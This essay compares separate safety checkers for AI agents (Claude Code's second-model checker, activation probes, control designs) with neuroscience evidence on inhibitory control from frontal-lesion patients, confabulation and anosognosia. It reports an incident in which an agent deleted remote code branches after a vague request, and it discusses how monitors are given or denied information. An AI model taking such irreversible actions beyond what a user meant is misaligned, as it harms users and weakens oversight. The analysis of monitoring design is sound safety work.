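# Separate safety checkers for AI and the evidence from inhibitory control in the brain

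## The question and the terms

A safety checker is a part of an AI system that examines what another part is about to do and can stop it. Developers add these checkers to AI agents, which are language models that run commands, change files and send data on a user's behalf. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident the company logged with its programming agent, Claude Code. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are lines of work in a store of code. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, wrote a pattern that matched some of them and issued a command to delete those. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

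Anthropic has since added a second model that examines risky commands before they run. It is designed to block commands like this one, because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. The agent receives the reason for each block and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system hands over to a person. In August 2026 Anthropic made this the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds that the arrangement "does not eliminate risk" and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes.

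In this case the agent is the capable model, the AI system that does the work and whose actions someone wants to limit. The second model is the separate checker. The design question is whether to put the limits in the checker, the capable model, or both. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) puts them in the capable model. Its agent writes a plan, may write a safety check of that plan, and then chooses between a tool call, a refusal and a final answer. The agent has "no separate gating module", and training shapes its refusals and tool calls together.

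The human brain is a reasonable place to look for evidence on this question. People pursue goals flexibly and mostly hold back from harmful acts, and neurologists have recorded for more than a century what happens when that restraint fails. But the terms used for brains and for AI overlap in misleading ways, especially "inhibition", so they need some care.

### Terms from machine learning

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions, and also teaches it refusal, which means declining a request. The model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are adjusted during training and normally stay fixed while people use the model. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights as it processes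 a text, so they change with every text.

At each layer of the network, the activations for one word form a list of several thousand numbers, which defines a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a line in this space along which some property varies. If h is the list of activations and r is a direction of length one, then r·h, the sum of the products of their matching entries, measures how far the text lies along that direction. If r is a direction for refusal, texts that the model is about to decline should score high and harmless ones low.

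A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into categories such as "allow" and "block". It can be a full language model or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. The simplest probe computes w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, and the list w and the single number b are learned from labelled examples. It raises an alarm when the result passes a threshold. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports a probe of this kind with 5,377 parameters, while two of the language models it tested as monitors have an estimated 8 billion or so each.

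Probes need little extra computation because the capable model has already computed h. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) counts only the probe's own arithmetic in its compute estimates, while a monitor that reads the text requires another full run of a model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a token is a word or part of one), several orders of magnitude fewer than even a small external classifier uses.

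### Four kinds of separation

"Separate" can mean at least four things when people apply it to a checker:

- Separate weights: the checker computes with its own numbers, so retraining the capable model leaves those numbers unchanged.
- Separate training: different examples and objectives shaped the checker, so a fault that training put into the capable model need not be in the checker too.
- Separate information: the checker receives a different input, so text that misleads the capable model may never reach it.
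- Separate authority: the checker's verdict takes effect whether or not the capable model goes along with it.

A design can have one of these without the others. A probe has its own weights and is trained for its own task, but it reads only the capable model's activations, so it cannot detect a danger that the model does not represent internally. A second copy of the capable model, instructed to review each action and given the power to block it, has separate authority, and its designer can also give it separate information. But it has the same weights and training as the original, so the two are likely to share blind spots.

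| Design | Weights | Training | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check written by the capable model itself | Shared | Shared | Shared | None |
| Probe that only raises an alarm | Own | Own, on the capable model's activations | Shared | None |
| Second copy of the capable model as reviewer | Shared | Shared | Designer's choice | Own |
| Claude Code's second model | Own, if the agent runs on a different model | Same company; overlap likely | Partly own | Own |

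The last row is less clear-cut than the others because it describes a real product. Anthropic runs its checker on Sonnet 4.6, one of its general-purpose models, and steers it with fixed written instructions. If the agent also runs on Sonnet 4.6, the two share the same weights and differ in their instructions, information and authority.

Developers disagree about how much a checker should see. Anthropic deletes the agent's own prose and the results of its tool calls from the checker's input, so that the agent's justifications and hostile text on a web page cannot sway the verdict. This also removes useful context. If the agent cancels "job abc123", for example, the checker cannot tell whether that name came from a search or was made up. The checker in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) receives the user's request, up to 20 earlier steps and the full proposed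 call, but not the model's reasoning. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, lets its checker open files before deciding, because whether a script is safe to run depends on what it contains.

Checkers also differ in how much authority they have. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, a block ends the whole run, and a checker error or timeout counts as a block. Anthropic's checker stops only the blocked action and lets the agent continue. Another part of Claude Code scans incoming web pages and files for planted instructions, and it can only add a warning to what the agent reads.

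That last arrangement depends on coupling, which is how strongly a judgement that an action is wrong changes what the system then does. A person who knows a remark is cruel and makes it anyway shows weak coupling. When a checker can block actions, the designer has fixed the coupling in ordinary code, at least for actions that pass through the checker. When the checker can only warn, or the capable model writes its own safety check, only training links the judgement to the action, so the system may correctly judge an action to be wrong and still take it.

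### Restraint in the brain

Inhibitory control is the ability to withhold, cancel or override an action, thought or response. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* gives the example of a stalking wolf, which has to delay its pounce until the best moment. In people, much of the research concerns the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, which helps to hold goals and control behaviour. How it does this is still partly unknown. *How Does the Brain Control Itself?* (Isaacs-Thomas, 2026) presents one recent theory, neuroscientist Earl Miller's proposal that brain waves organise the activity of cortical neurons. Some researchers think one part of the prefrontal cortex, the right inferior frontal cortex, is the brain's brake on action, but others dispute this.

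The basal ganglia are a group of connected cell clusters below the cortex that help to start and suppress movements. Researchers at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge studied how frontal regions might act on other regions by scanning people who were either stopping an action or suppressing a memory. The right prefrontal cortex was active in much the same way in both tasks, but it influenced the motor cortex when people stopped an action and the hippocampus, a region needed for remembering, when they suppressed a memory.

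Many accounts call inhibitory control "distributed", meaning that a single act of restraint engages regions in several brain networks. Zhang, Geng and Lee (2017), in *Large-scale functional neural network correlates of response inhibition*, pooled 225 brain-imaging studies of tasks in which people withheld a response, cancelled one or ignored a distraction. Of the consistently active areas, 36% were in the fronto-parietal network, 27% and 18% in two attention networks, and 13% in the default mode network, which researchers more often associate with rest and inward thought. *Related neural networks underlie suppression of emotion, memory, motor processes* likewise found at least three networks involved in all three kinds of suppression.

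A distributed system can be unevenly spread and can contain a specialised part. In the pooled studies, the three largest clusters were all in the right hemisphere. But activity in a scanner does not prove that a region is necessary, because the region may be active because the person is paying attention or noticing a mistake. Evidence of necessity has to come from brain damage or from direct interference with the brain.

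Damage can also be a disconnection, the loss of fibres joining regions that remain intact. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied people who had undergone surgery to disconnect their hemispheres. He used the term "interpreter" for a left-hemisphere process that makes up explanations of one's own behaviour. Confabulation is the broader term for a false account given sincerely.

### Inhibition by neurons and restraint of behaviour

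An inhibitory neuron makes the neurons it contacts less likely to fire, usually by releasing the chemical GABA. These cells are found throughout the cortex. *Excitatory-Inhibitory Homeostasis and Diaschisis* puts their share at about 20% of cortical neurons in humans, while *Of mice and men* gives 30% in humans and 12% in mice. Cell counts from two regions of the human temporal lobe in *Conservation and divergence of cortical cell organization in human and mouse* fit the higher human figure, with inhibitory neurons making up 11% of all cells and excitatory neurons 26%. Chen, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Organizational Principles of the Primate Cerebral Cortex at the Single‐Cell Level*, mapped more than 25 million neurons across the whole macaque cortex and found that most clusters of excitatory neurons are next to a cluster of inhibitory ones.

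According to *Development of GABAergic Interneurons in the Human Cerebral Cortex*, GABAergic interneurons control the flow of information, keep the activity of excitatory neurons within range and set the timing of networks. A brain needs all of these functions to see a face or throw a ball, whether or not there is an action to hold back. The presence of these cells in a patch of tissue therefore doesn't mean that the patch has its own safety checker.

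The two meanings of "inhibition" can differ sharply, since inhibitory neurons in the basal ganglia help to start a movement and excitatory neurons in the frontal cortex help to stop it. *Basal ganglia for beginners* (Rocha, Freire and colleagues, 2023) describes the circuit. The output cells of the basal ganglia are inhibitory, and while they fire they keep the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, from exciting the motor cortex. To release a movement, the cortex excites inhibitory neurons in the striatum, the main input region of the basal ganglia. Those neurons silence the output cells, and the thalamus can then excite the motor cortex. To stop a movement quickly, the frontal cortex sends an excitatory signal to the subthalamic nucleus, another part of the basal ganglia, which excites the output cells so that they inhibit the thalamus again.

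Something similar probably holds across the cortex. *Excitatory-Inhibitory Homeostasis and Diaschisis* notes that long-range cortical connections are almost all excitatory. A frontal region that restrains a distant one must therefore work mostly by exciting cells that then inhibit others nearby. It may not need to send a "stop" signal. *The role of the right inferior frontal gyrus* suggests that the prefrontal cortex may simply strengthen the wanted option, which then wins a local competition and suppresses its rival as a side effect.

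A small drug experiment weakly supports the same conclusion, but the anatomy is better evidence. In *Effects of Diazepam on Reaction Times to Stop and Go*, Sarkar, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) gave nine volunteers diazepam, which strengthens the effect of GABA. The volunteers had to release a button at a green light but keep holding it if a red light followed. If more neural inhibition meant more restraint, they should have stopped faster on the drug. Instead, after 10 mg their estimated stopping time rose by 27 milliseconds from a baseline of about 200, while placebo left it almost unchanged. But nine people is a very small sample, two of them co-wrote the paper, and earlier studies had found no effect on stopping at this dose. Sarkar and colleagues also cite work showing the opposite pattern, in which people with less GABA stopped more slowly.

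Werner, Inzlicht and Ford (2022), in *Whither Inhibition?*, go further and argue that psychologists should stop treating inhibition as a process. They see it as a goal, such as not eating the cupcake, which people can reach by looking away, leaving the room or thinking about the consequences. They allow that the stopping of movements may be an exception. Even if the proposal is not entirely right, a person's success in holding back does not reveal which mechanism produced it.

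### What a comparison with the brain can do

In an argument from analogy, we start with two things that are alike in some respects and infer that a further feature of one is plausibly present in the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) stresses that the conclusion does not follow with certainty. Support ranges from a strong prediction to merely a reason to take an idea seriously. A comparison with the brain has three legitimate uses in designing AI systems.

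Evidence from the brain can show that a kind of design is possible. If brains restrain action through many interacting regions, then restraint does not always require a single separate checker. How reassuring this is depends on how well human restraint works, and the record is mixed. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) argue for learning from the brain but concede that humans wage war, favour their own groups and can be manipulated. They recommend copying only selected properties.

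A comparison can also suggest a mechanism. One candidate is the fast route from the frontal cortex to the subthalamic nucleus, which can halt an action already being prepared. An engineer could try to build a counterpart. But a bad analogy can misdirect research for years. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and looked for harmonic patterns in the light that atoms emit. Quantum theory later explained that light in an entirely different way.

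The third use of the brain evidence is to warn of a possible failure. If brain damage can leave a person's judgement intact but stop it from controlling what they do, designers have a reason to test whether the same can happen in a model. This use requires less similarity between brains and models than promising that a design will work, because a warning only has to justify running the test.

None of this can prove that an AI design will work. Brains and language models differ in ways that matter for separation. A developer can keep a capable model's arguments away from its checker by deleting them from the checker's input, but nobody can do that to a prefrontal cortex. Whether a finding carries over also depends on the level it describes. Mineault and colleagues distinguish the task a brain is solving, the procedure it uses and the cells that carry out the procedure, and they expect tasks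 and procedures to be the easiest to copy selectively. A claim that restraint needs a route from judgement to action could apply to a machine at those levels, but the proportion of inhibitory neurons has no obvious counterpart in a language model's weights.

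## What patients with frontal lobe damage do and say

In 1848 an explosion drove an iron bar through the head of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman in Vermont, and he survived. Textbooks often use his case to show that frontal damage can ruin a person's character and leave the intellect intact, but the original record is thinner and less clear. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* describes Gage as keeping his movement, speech, memory and intelligence but no longer caring about other people's feelings or his own commitments. *Economic and social values in the brain* quotes an early description of Gage as a man who "does not estimate size or money accurately" and who would have turned down $1,000 for a few pebbles, which is hard to reconcile with an intact intellect. He also spent several years driving stagecoaches in Chile, which is hard to reconcile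 with an inability to keep commitments. His doctor published the main account of the personality change twenty years after the accident, and nobody examined Gage's brain when he died.

Doctors have documented later patients better, but the reasoning is the same. If damage takes away one ability and spares another, the two cannot depend on exactly the same tissue. One well-tested patient can establish this, unless the lost ability was just the more demanding of the two. A second patient with the opposite pattern rules out that explanation.

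It is much harder to work out which part of the brain the lost ability depended on, because strokes follow blood vessels, and tumours and head injuries cross the borders between regions. *The Frontal Lobes* lists other ways patients differ, including the side, size and cause of the damage, the patient's age, and whether the damage is recent or old. Brains also reorganise, so a patient tested years after the damage shows the effects of recovery as well as injury. Doctors are more likely to write up striking cases than dull ones, so case reports are a poor guide to how often a given lesion produces a given symptom.

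Studies of groups of patients show more reliably how common a behavior is, but the groups are usually small. Although the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, is among the most discussed regions in this literature, most lesion studies of it describe a single patient or a group of fewer than ten, according to *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*. That paper's sample of 25 patients is large for the field.

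### Using whatever is within reach

In 1983 the French neurologist François Lhermitte described patients who used the objects he put in front of them, even when they had no reason to. According to *Utilization Behavior* (Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone, 2014), he moved an everyday object, such as a glass, into view and then within reach of a free hand, and gave no instruction. A healthy person would probably ask what to do with it. These patients took it and used it, and said afterwards that they had wanted to. Lhermitte called this utilization behaviour. He thought the frontal lobes no longer inhibited the parietal lobes, further back in the brain, which therefore drove the hand towards objects.

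If a doctor silently holds out a glass, the patient may reasonably take this as a request to use it. To avoid this problem, Tim Shallice and colleagues, in *The origins of utilization behaviour* (1989), gave a patient other tasks and did not draw attention to the objects nearby. The patient, who had damage low on the inner side of both frontal lobes, still picked up the objects and used them. This happened most often in the short gaps between tasks, and more often when the tasks involved listening and speaking than when they occupied the eyes and hands.

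That timing fits a theory Shallice had developed with Donald Norman. The sight of a familiar object activates a learned routine for using it, and active routines compete by inhibiting one another. In routine situations, this competition is enough to select an action. In unfamiliar or ambiguous ones, a supervisory system that depends on the frontal lobes strengthens one routine or suppresses another. Without this system, the routine with the strongest trigger wins. When a patient is busy drawing, that routine is strong enough to inhibit the others, but in a gap between tasks, the routine for using the nearest object has little competition.

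Iaccarino and colleagues describe a different explanation, by Gary Goldberg. He proposed that a system on the inner side of the frontal lobes drives actions people start themselves, while a system on the outer side drives responses to things around them. Damage to the inner system therefore lets the surroundings control behaviour. On this view, a patient reaches for the glass because self-started action has weakened, and it may be misleading to look for a failure of inhibition.

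It is not clear how common utilization behaviour is. Besnard, Allain and colleagues (2010), in *Utilization behavior*, tested 25 patients with frontal damage, 10 with damage further back and 35 healthy people. To Lhermitte's and Shallice's methods they added a third, in which people describe an everyday activity aloud while the examiner suddenly uncovers some objects. Members of the same team later applied all three methods to 60 patients, 30 of whom had frontal damage. Shallice's method produced no utilization behaviour. Lhermitte's produced it in 3 of the 30 frontal patients, and the new method, the most sensitive, produced it in 12, which is still fewer than half.

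The figures for disease vary just as much. Iaccarino and colleagues cite one study that found the behaviour in 80% of patients with frontotemporal dementia, which destroys frontal and temporal tissue, and another that never observed it. Lhermitte himself found utilization or imitation of the examiner in 18 of 60 psychiatric patients, all 18 of whom had major depression. These findings make it hard to treat the behaviour as a reliable sign of a frontal lesion.

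Doctors have also reported utilization behaviour after damage outside the frontal cortex, including damage to the thalamus, the caudate nucleus (part of the basal ganglia) and the white matter, the bundled nerve fibres beneath the cortex. One 72-year-old man had a stroke in the white matter under the upper left frontal lobe, and the doctors who described him suggested that utilization behaviour might be a disconnection syndrome, meaning one caused by damage to the connections between brain regions. This is possible, but a stroke in white matter can interrupt several pathways at once, so one patient cannot show which of them mattered.

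Besnard, in *Contrôle exécutif et comportement d'utilisation d'objets*, argues that utilization behaviour can occur without impaired executive control (the planning and regulation of one's thoughts and actions). Some patients with this behaviour score normally on tests such as the Stroop, in which a person must name the colour of the ink and ignore the colour word it spells. Such a patient can override a strong habit when told to, yet fail to leave a glass alone when nobody has mentioned it. A normal score on one test of inhibitory control is therefore weak evidence of restraint in other situations. The same is true of cancelling a movement, which researchers have tested in other patients with frontal lesions.

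### Patient EVR

EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985, had a large tumour removed from above his eyes. This left damage to the inner and lower parts of both frontal lobes. Before the operation he was a successful accountant, a married father of two and a leader in his community. *Executive function in high-functioning autism* reports that afterwards his intelligence and memory remained above average, and he did very well on many neuropsychological tests. But he drifted through several jobs, went into a risky business with someone of doubtful reputation, went bankrupt and was divorced twice in two years. Choosing a restaurant could take him two hours or more, because he went through the seating plan and menu of each one.

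EVR still knew how people ought to behave. When Jeffrey Saver and Damasio later gave him hypothetical social problems, he could propose solutions, foresee their consequences and reason about moral dilemmas at least as well as healthy people. He struggled when he had to choose for himself. In the terms used here, his judgement was good but only weakly coupled to action.

This is the most natural reading of the case, but there are two reasons for caution. A test question sets out the problem and ends once the person has answered, whereas in real life people have to identify the problem themselves, the options keep changing, and a bad decision may take months to show. EVR may also have had a subtler defect of judgement that the tests were too easy to reveal.

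The other reason is that what people say about an imaginary choice is a poor guide to what they do in a real one. *The role of social cognition in decision making* compares two findings in patients with ventromedial damage. When asked what someone should do in moral dilemmas, the patients were more willing than other people to endorse pushing a man in front of a trolley for the greater good. When they made choices themselves in a bargaining game with real money, they were also more likely to reject unfair offers, even though they lost money by doing so. A simple loss of emotion might explain the first result, but it cannot explain both.

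A card game that Antoine Bechara and colleagues introduced in 1994 shows more clearly what goes wrong. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* reviews the results. Players draw from several decks, some of which pay well at first but lose money in the long run, while others pay less but make money overall. Healthy people gradually moved to the good decks, but patients with ventromedial damage kept going back to the bad ones, even after repeated losses.

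The researchers considered that the patients might be unusually attracted to rewards, insensitive to punishment, or insensitive to the future. To tell these explanations apart, they made another version of the task in which the penalties came immediately and the rewards later. The good decks now had heavy penalties but even larger delayed rewards, so a player who craved rewards or ignored penalties should have done well. The patients again preferred the bad decks, which suggests that they were insensitive to the future. The result also counts against the idea that they simply lack a brake on temptation, because this time they avoided the decks with the larger rewards.

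### Knowing a rule and breaking it

The neuropsychologist Brenda Milner studied patients in Montreal after surgeons had removed brain tissue to treat their epilepsy. One of her tests was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and hears only "right" or "wrong" after each card. After a run of correct answers, the examiner changes the sorting rule without saying so. In 1963 Milner reported that patients with damage to the upper outer part of the frontal lobes tended to keep using the old rule long after it stopped working. Some of them could say what they should be doing but still did not do it.

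*Brenda Milner* describes a drawing test with a similar result. Patients had five minutes to invent as many doodles as they could, but the drawings were not allowed to represent anything. Patients with damage to the right frontal lobe produced few designs and tended to repeat themselves. They also often broke the rule and drew recognisable things, such as stick people. The same patients therefore showed both too little output and too little restraint on a single test.

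The British neuroscientist John Duncan called a related failure goal neglect. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* defines it as breaking task rules despite explicitly understanding them, and calls it characteristic of major frontal lobe damage. In Duncan's test, as described in *Binet's Error*, pairs of letters and digits flash by on a screen, and the person has to read out only the letters on one side. Occasionally a cue appears that may mean "switch to the other side". The researchers check beforehand that the person understands and remembers the instructions. Many people still ignore the cue, although *The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities* notes that they can repeat the instruction after the test.

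To explain why patients can state a rule but fail to follow it, Duncan suggests that people turn instructions into a working model of the task, and that this model has limited room. As the instructions become more complicated, some of them drop out of the model or get too little weight, although the person can still recite them. Healthy older adults with lower fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems) show goal neglect too. If he is right, frontal damage makes an ordinary limitation worse and need not break a specific connection between patients' knowledge of the rule and their behaviour.

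These patients' judgement may also be less intact than it seems. Frontal damage often leaves a person's IQ unchanged, which puzzled researchers who regarded the frontal lobes as the seat of intelligence. Duncan pointed out that IQ tests mix fluid intelligence with knowledge acquired earlier in life. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* cites evidence that damage to certain frontal and parietal regions specifically impairs fluid reasoning. A patient with a normal IQ could therefore have lost some of the ability needed to apply a rule while attending to other things. Saying that such a patient knew the rule but couldn't act on it may often overstate how well he knew it.

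### Prefrontal leucotomy

The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz introduced prefrontal leucotomy as a treatment for mental illness in 1935. In the standard version, the surgeon cut through the white matter of both frontal lobes, severing many of the fibres between the prefrontal cortex and the rest of the brain. More than 10,000 people in England and Wales had the operation between 1942 and 1954, according to *Family influence and psychiatric care*.

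*Localized cortical chronic traumatic encephalopathy pathology after single, severe axonal injury* reports on the brains of five leucotomised people with schizophrenia, who died at an average age of 78. All five had severe white-matter damage at the cut and almost none behind it. In front of the cut, the white matter ranged from intact to moderately scarred. The researchers also found patches of cortical disease of a kind that usually follows repeated head injuries. The operation was meant to spare the cortex, but by old age some of the cortex was abnormal, so the damage was not limited to the severed connections.

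The follow-up studies are large, but they measured the wrong outcomes for the present question. *The Results in 178 Cases of Prefrontal Leucotomy* (Hare, 1952) describes every psychiatric patient who had the operation at the Bristol mental hospitals over a decade. Three quarters had schizophrenia, and doctors had generally chosen people for whom other treatments had failed and who had almost no prospect of recovering on their own. One year later, about 30% were out of hospital, 35% were still in hospital but improved, and 31% were unchanged or worse. Among the first 100 patients, 34 were out of hospital after five years. Five of the 178 died directly from the surgery.

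Hare thought the operation was "on the whole of value", but he had no control group and doubted that anyone could still assemble one. He also noted that discharge rates varied with diagnostic fashion and staff enthusiasm. In England and Wales, more than 40% of patients reportedly recovered or greatly improved. *Family influence and psychiatric care* questions this figure because the study came too early to assess long-term effects.

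Hare graded patients mainly by whether they had left hospital, because he accepted the criticism that ratings such as "improved" were subjective. Discharge can be verified, but patients might have become easier to send home because they had stopped shouting or because they no longer wanted anything. His tables contain no measure of initiative or restraint, so they cannot distinguish these cases.

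Other observers did notice a loss of initiative. One, quoted in *Family influence and psychiatric care*, thought that every patient probably lost "some spontaneity, some sparkle, some flavour of the personality". Accounts of leucotomy also describe tactlessness and childish behaviour. Neurologists commonly associate apathy with damage to the inner side of the frontal lobes and disinhibition with damage to the underside, so surgery might have been able to cause one without the other. Standard leucotomy could not show whether this was possible, because it cut fibres from both areas.

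Later operations were narrower. In a cingulotomy, the surgeon targets the cingulum, a bundle of fibres on the inner side of each hemisphere. *The cingulum bundle* explains that the results are hard to interpret because the operation also destroys some nearby cortex, and because the early studies often lacked a suitable control group, formal testing after surgery, and assessors who did not know which patients had been operated on.

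A more recent paper, *Anterior capsulotomy and accumbensotomy of obsessive-compulsive disorder with obsessional slowness*, describes a woman whose surgeons made small lesions in a pathway that links the frontal lobes with deeper structures. Her obsessive-compulsive symptoms improved at first and then partly returned. Within a month she no longer cared about things that had been important to her, neglected her hygiene, and laughed to herself for no apparent reason. These changes were permanent. Even small, targeted lesions had reduced her initiative and apparently some of her restraint, though evidence from a single patient who was severely ill before the surgery isn't conclusive.

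Goldberg's theory of utilization behaviour suggests why initiative and restraint might be hard to separate. If damage weakens the actions that people start for themselves, the remaining actions are mostly responses to whatever is in front of them. The same patient can then sit idle for hours but grab every glass within reach. EVR was similar in that he could hardly choose a restaurant yet rushed into a ruinous business. Initiative and restraint probably depend on partly different tissue, but none of these surgical reports describes an operation that removed one and left the other intact.

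### False memories and the failed check

Some patients with brain damage give false accounts of their lives and believe them. *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations* (Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod, 1996) describes a 58-year-old woman with severe amnesia after a burst artery and surgery to repair it. One morning she packed a suitcase and told a nurse she was leaving to feed her small son. All her children were adults, and she became upset when people told her so.

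The philosopher William Hirstein's general explanation of confabulation has two steps, according to Penguin Random House's summary of his book *Brain Fiction*. The brain produces a plausible-sounding answer, and then a separate process that should recognise the answer as false fails to reject it. On this account, healthy people also come up with wrong answers but usually catch them. Hirstein's *Self-Deception and Confabulation* names three conditions that most often lead to confabulation: Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder often caused by alcoholism and malnutrition; denial of one's own disability; and surgical separation of the two hemispheres.

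If Hirstein is right, there should be patients whose check has failed but most of whose other abilities have survived. Schnider and colleagues came close to finding such patients. They studied 16 people with severe amnesia. Six of them, the "spontaneous" confabulators, had at some point acted on their false beliefs. The team also counted "provoked" confabulations, which were words not on a list that any of the 16 produced when trying to recall it.

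The two kinds were largely independent. The woman with the suitcase produced no false words in the list test. Another patient, a 42-year-old woman who had been hit by a car, produced 37, but she never confabulated in conversation or acted on a false belief. Since each patient showed one kind without the other, the two cannot simply be milder and more severe forms of the same problem.

The researchers then tested three explanations. One was that patients invent things to fill gaps in their memory. To give everyone a gap to fill, they asked 15 questions about things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?". The spontaneous confabulators answered 3.2 on average, the other amnesic patients 1.1 and healthy people 0.8. The difference was not statistically significant, and two of the five confabulators who took the test answered none. This rules out gap-filling as the general cause,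 but the study had too few patients to rule it out as a contributing one.

The next possibility was that confabulators fail to store new information. Patients watched a series of 120 pictures, some of them repeated, and had to say whether each one had already appeared in that series. The confabulators did about as well as the other amnesic patients, and some of them scored in the normal range.

The third test asked whether patients could tell when a memory came from. An hour later they saw the same pictures again, but different ones recurred. They were told to forget the first session and to report only pictures that had already appeared in the second. Every picture now looked familiar, so familiarity was no longer any help. For each session the researchers divided the false alarms by the hits (correctly reported repeats), and then calculated how much this ratio had risen:

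(false alarms₂ ÷ hits₂) − (false alarms₁ ÷ hits₁)

For example, a patient with 36 hits in each session, 2 false alarms in the first and 18 in the second would score 18/36 − 2/36, or about 0.44. All five spontaneous confabulators who took the test scored higher than every other amnesic patient and every healthy person. They did no worse than the other amnesic patients on standard frontal tests, including the Stroop. They seemed specifically unable to set aside memories that did not belong to the present.

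Relias Media's *A Mechanism of Confabulation Revealed* summarises a later experiment with similar findings. Schnider and Radek Ptak compared six patients who acted on invented stories with 12 other amnesic patients, and concluded that confabulators may activate too many memories and fail to suppress the irrelevant ones.

In *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, Schnider (2013) locates this filter in the rear inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes. The lesions of 14 patients who had confused reality for weeks or months overlapped most there, and the same area was active when healthy people did the picture test in a scanner. The scan evidence strengthens the case because lesion overlap alone can mislead. A burst artery tends to damage the same tissue whether or not that tissue causes the symptom.

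Recordings of electrical activity in healthy people's brains suggest that the filter works very early. At 200 to 300 milliseconds, their brains responded differently to pictures that belonged only to an earlier session, before the signs of recognition at 400 to 600 milliseconds. This does not fit easily with Hirstein's view that the brain first produces an answer and then checks it. If Schnider is right, the memory already feels current by the time the patient is aware of it, and a later check may find nothing suspicious.

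Schnider also doubts that the filter evolved to check thoughts against reality. Animals learn to stop responding to a signal when it is no longer followed by a reward, which psychologists call extinction. Damage to the corresponding area impairs extinction in monkeys. Schnider's team asked amnesic patients to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Those who confused reality learned the rule as well as the others, but had more trouble switching when the target moved to the other face. Schnider thinks that the brain uses the same "expected event did not happen" signal to mark a memory as out of date, and so did not need to evolve a separate mechanism.

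He acknowledges important gaps in his theory. Only a minority of people with the typical lesion confuse reality for long. Virtually all those whose confusion follows an orbitofrontal lesion eventually recover, though some take many months. Either other tissue can do the same job or the brain reorganises, so the damaged area is less essential than the lesion maps suggest. The theory also explains only some confabulation, because relatively few of the patients who give false answers in conversation have a faulty filter.

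### Other explanations of confabulation

Several researchers dispute the idea of a failed filter. Gianfranco Dalla Barba attributes confabulation to a disturbance in the awareness of personal time, to which the hippocampus contributes. He has argued that patients with extensive hippocampal damage do not confabulate, but Schnider says that some do. They agree that filling gaps in memory is not the main cause. As *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* points out, confabulating patients, like healthy people, answer "I don't know" to questions such as what they did on 13 March 1985.

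Another proposal is that patients confabulate because the false version is more pleasant. Some studies have found that confabulations tend to be positive, but others have recorded very dark ones. *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* tested whether pleasant material disrupts the filter and found that it does not. Wishes may still shape what a patient says. The woman with the suitcase may have had many outdated memories, and it would not be surprising if she acted on the ones she cared about.

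Asher Gilboa and colleagues argue instead that patients fail to monitor the content of what they retrieve. They found confabulating patients who failed both Schnider's picture test and a test that required telling very similar items apart. Schnider accepts that both problems may contribute in some patients. That would fit Hirstein's account better than a single early filter does, because it allows for a later check.

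Metapsychology's reviewer questions the two-step structure of Hirstein's theory in *Brain Fiction*. The reviewer takes Hirstein to mean that the brain must first produce an implausible answer, and objects that many confabulations are plausible. Someone who did not know that a patient had been in hospital for six months would have no reason to doubt the patient's story about last weekend. The process that produces these answers may be working normally, in which case the theory has "a stage too many". This is a fair criticism if Hirstein requires two faults. It is a much weaker objection to the more modest claim that a normal process makes up answers and a damaged one fails to reject them.

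### Denial of paralysis

Some people who are paralysed on one side after a stroke insist that they can move normally, a condition called anosognosia for hemiplegia. It occurs in 10–18% of patients with weakness on one side soon after a stroke, according to *The neurological implications of metacognition*. In severe cases, patients continue to deny the paralysis even when tested directly. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* reports that a patient asked to clap may claim to have done so.

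One explanation, which closely resembles Hirstein's failed check, is that the brain's usual comparison between intended and actual movements no longer detects a mismatch. The patient intends to clap, and nothing corrects the impression that clapping occurred. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* lists several alternatives. Patients may get no sensation from the limb that would reveal its weakness, or they may feel it moving, as some amputees feel a missing arm move. The denial may also be a defence against distress. Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn interviewed relatives and found that patients with anosognosia had been more inclined to deny problems even before their illness. This evidence is suggestive at best, because later events easily colour relatives' memories of someone's character.

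Emotion does seem to affect how aware patients are of their paralysis. Besharati, Forkel and colleagues (2014), in *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, induced positive and negative emotions in patients with right-hemisphere strokes. Negative emotion made the patients with anosognosia more aware of their paralysis, and positive emotion did not. If denial were only a defence against distress, one would expect distress to strengthen it.

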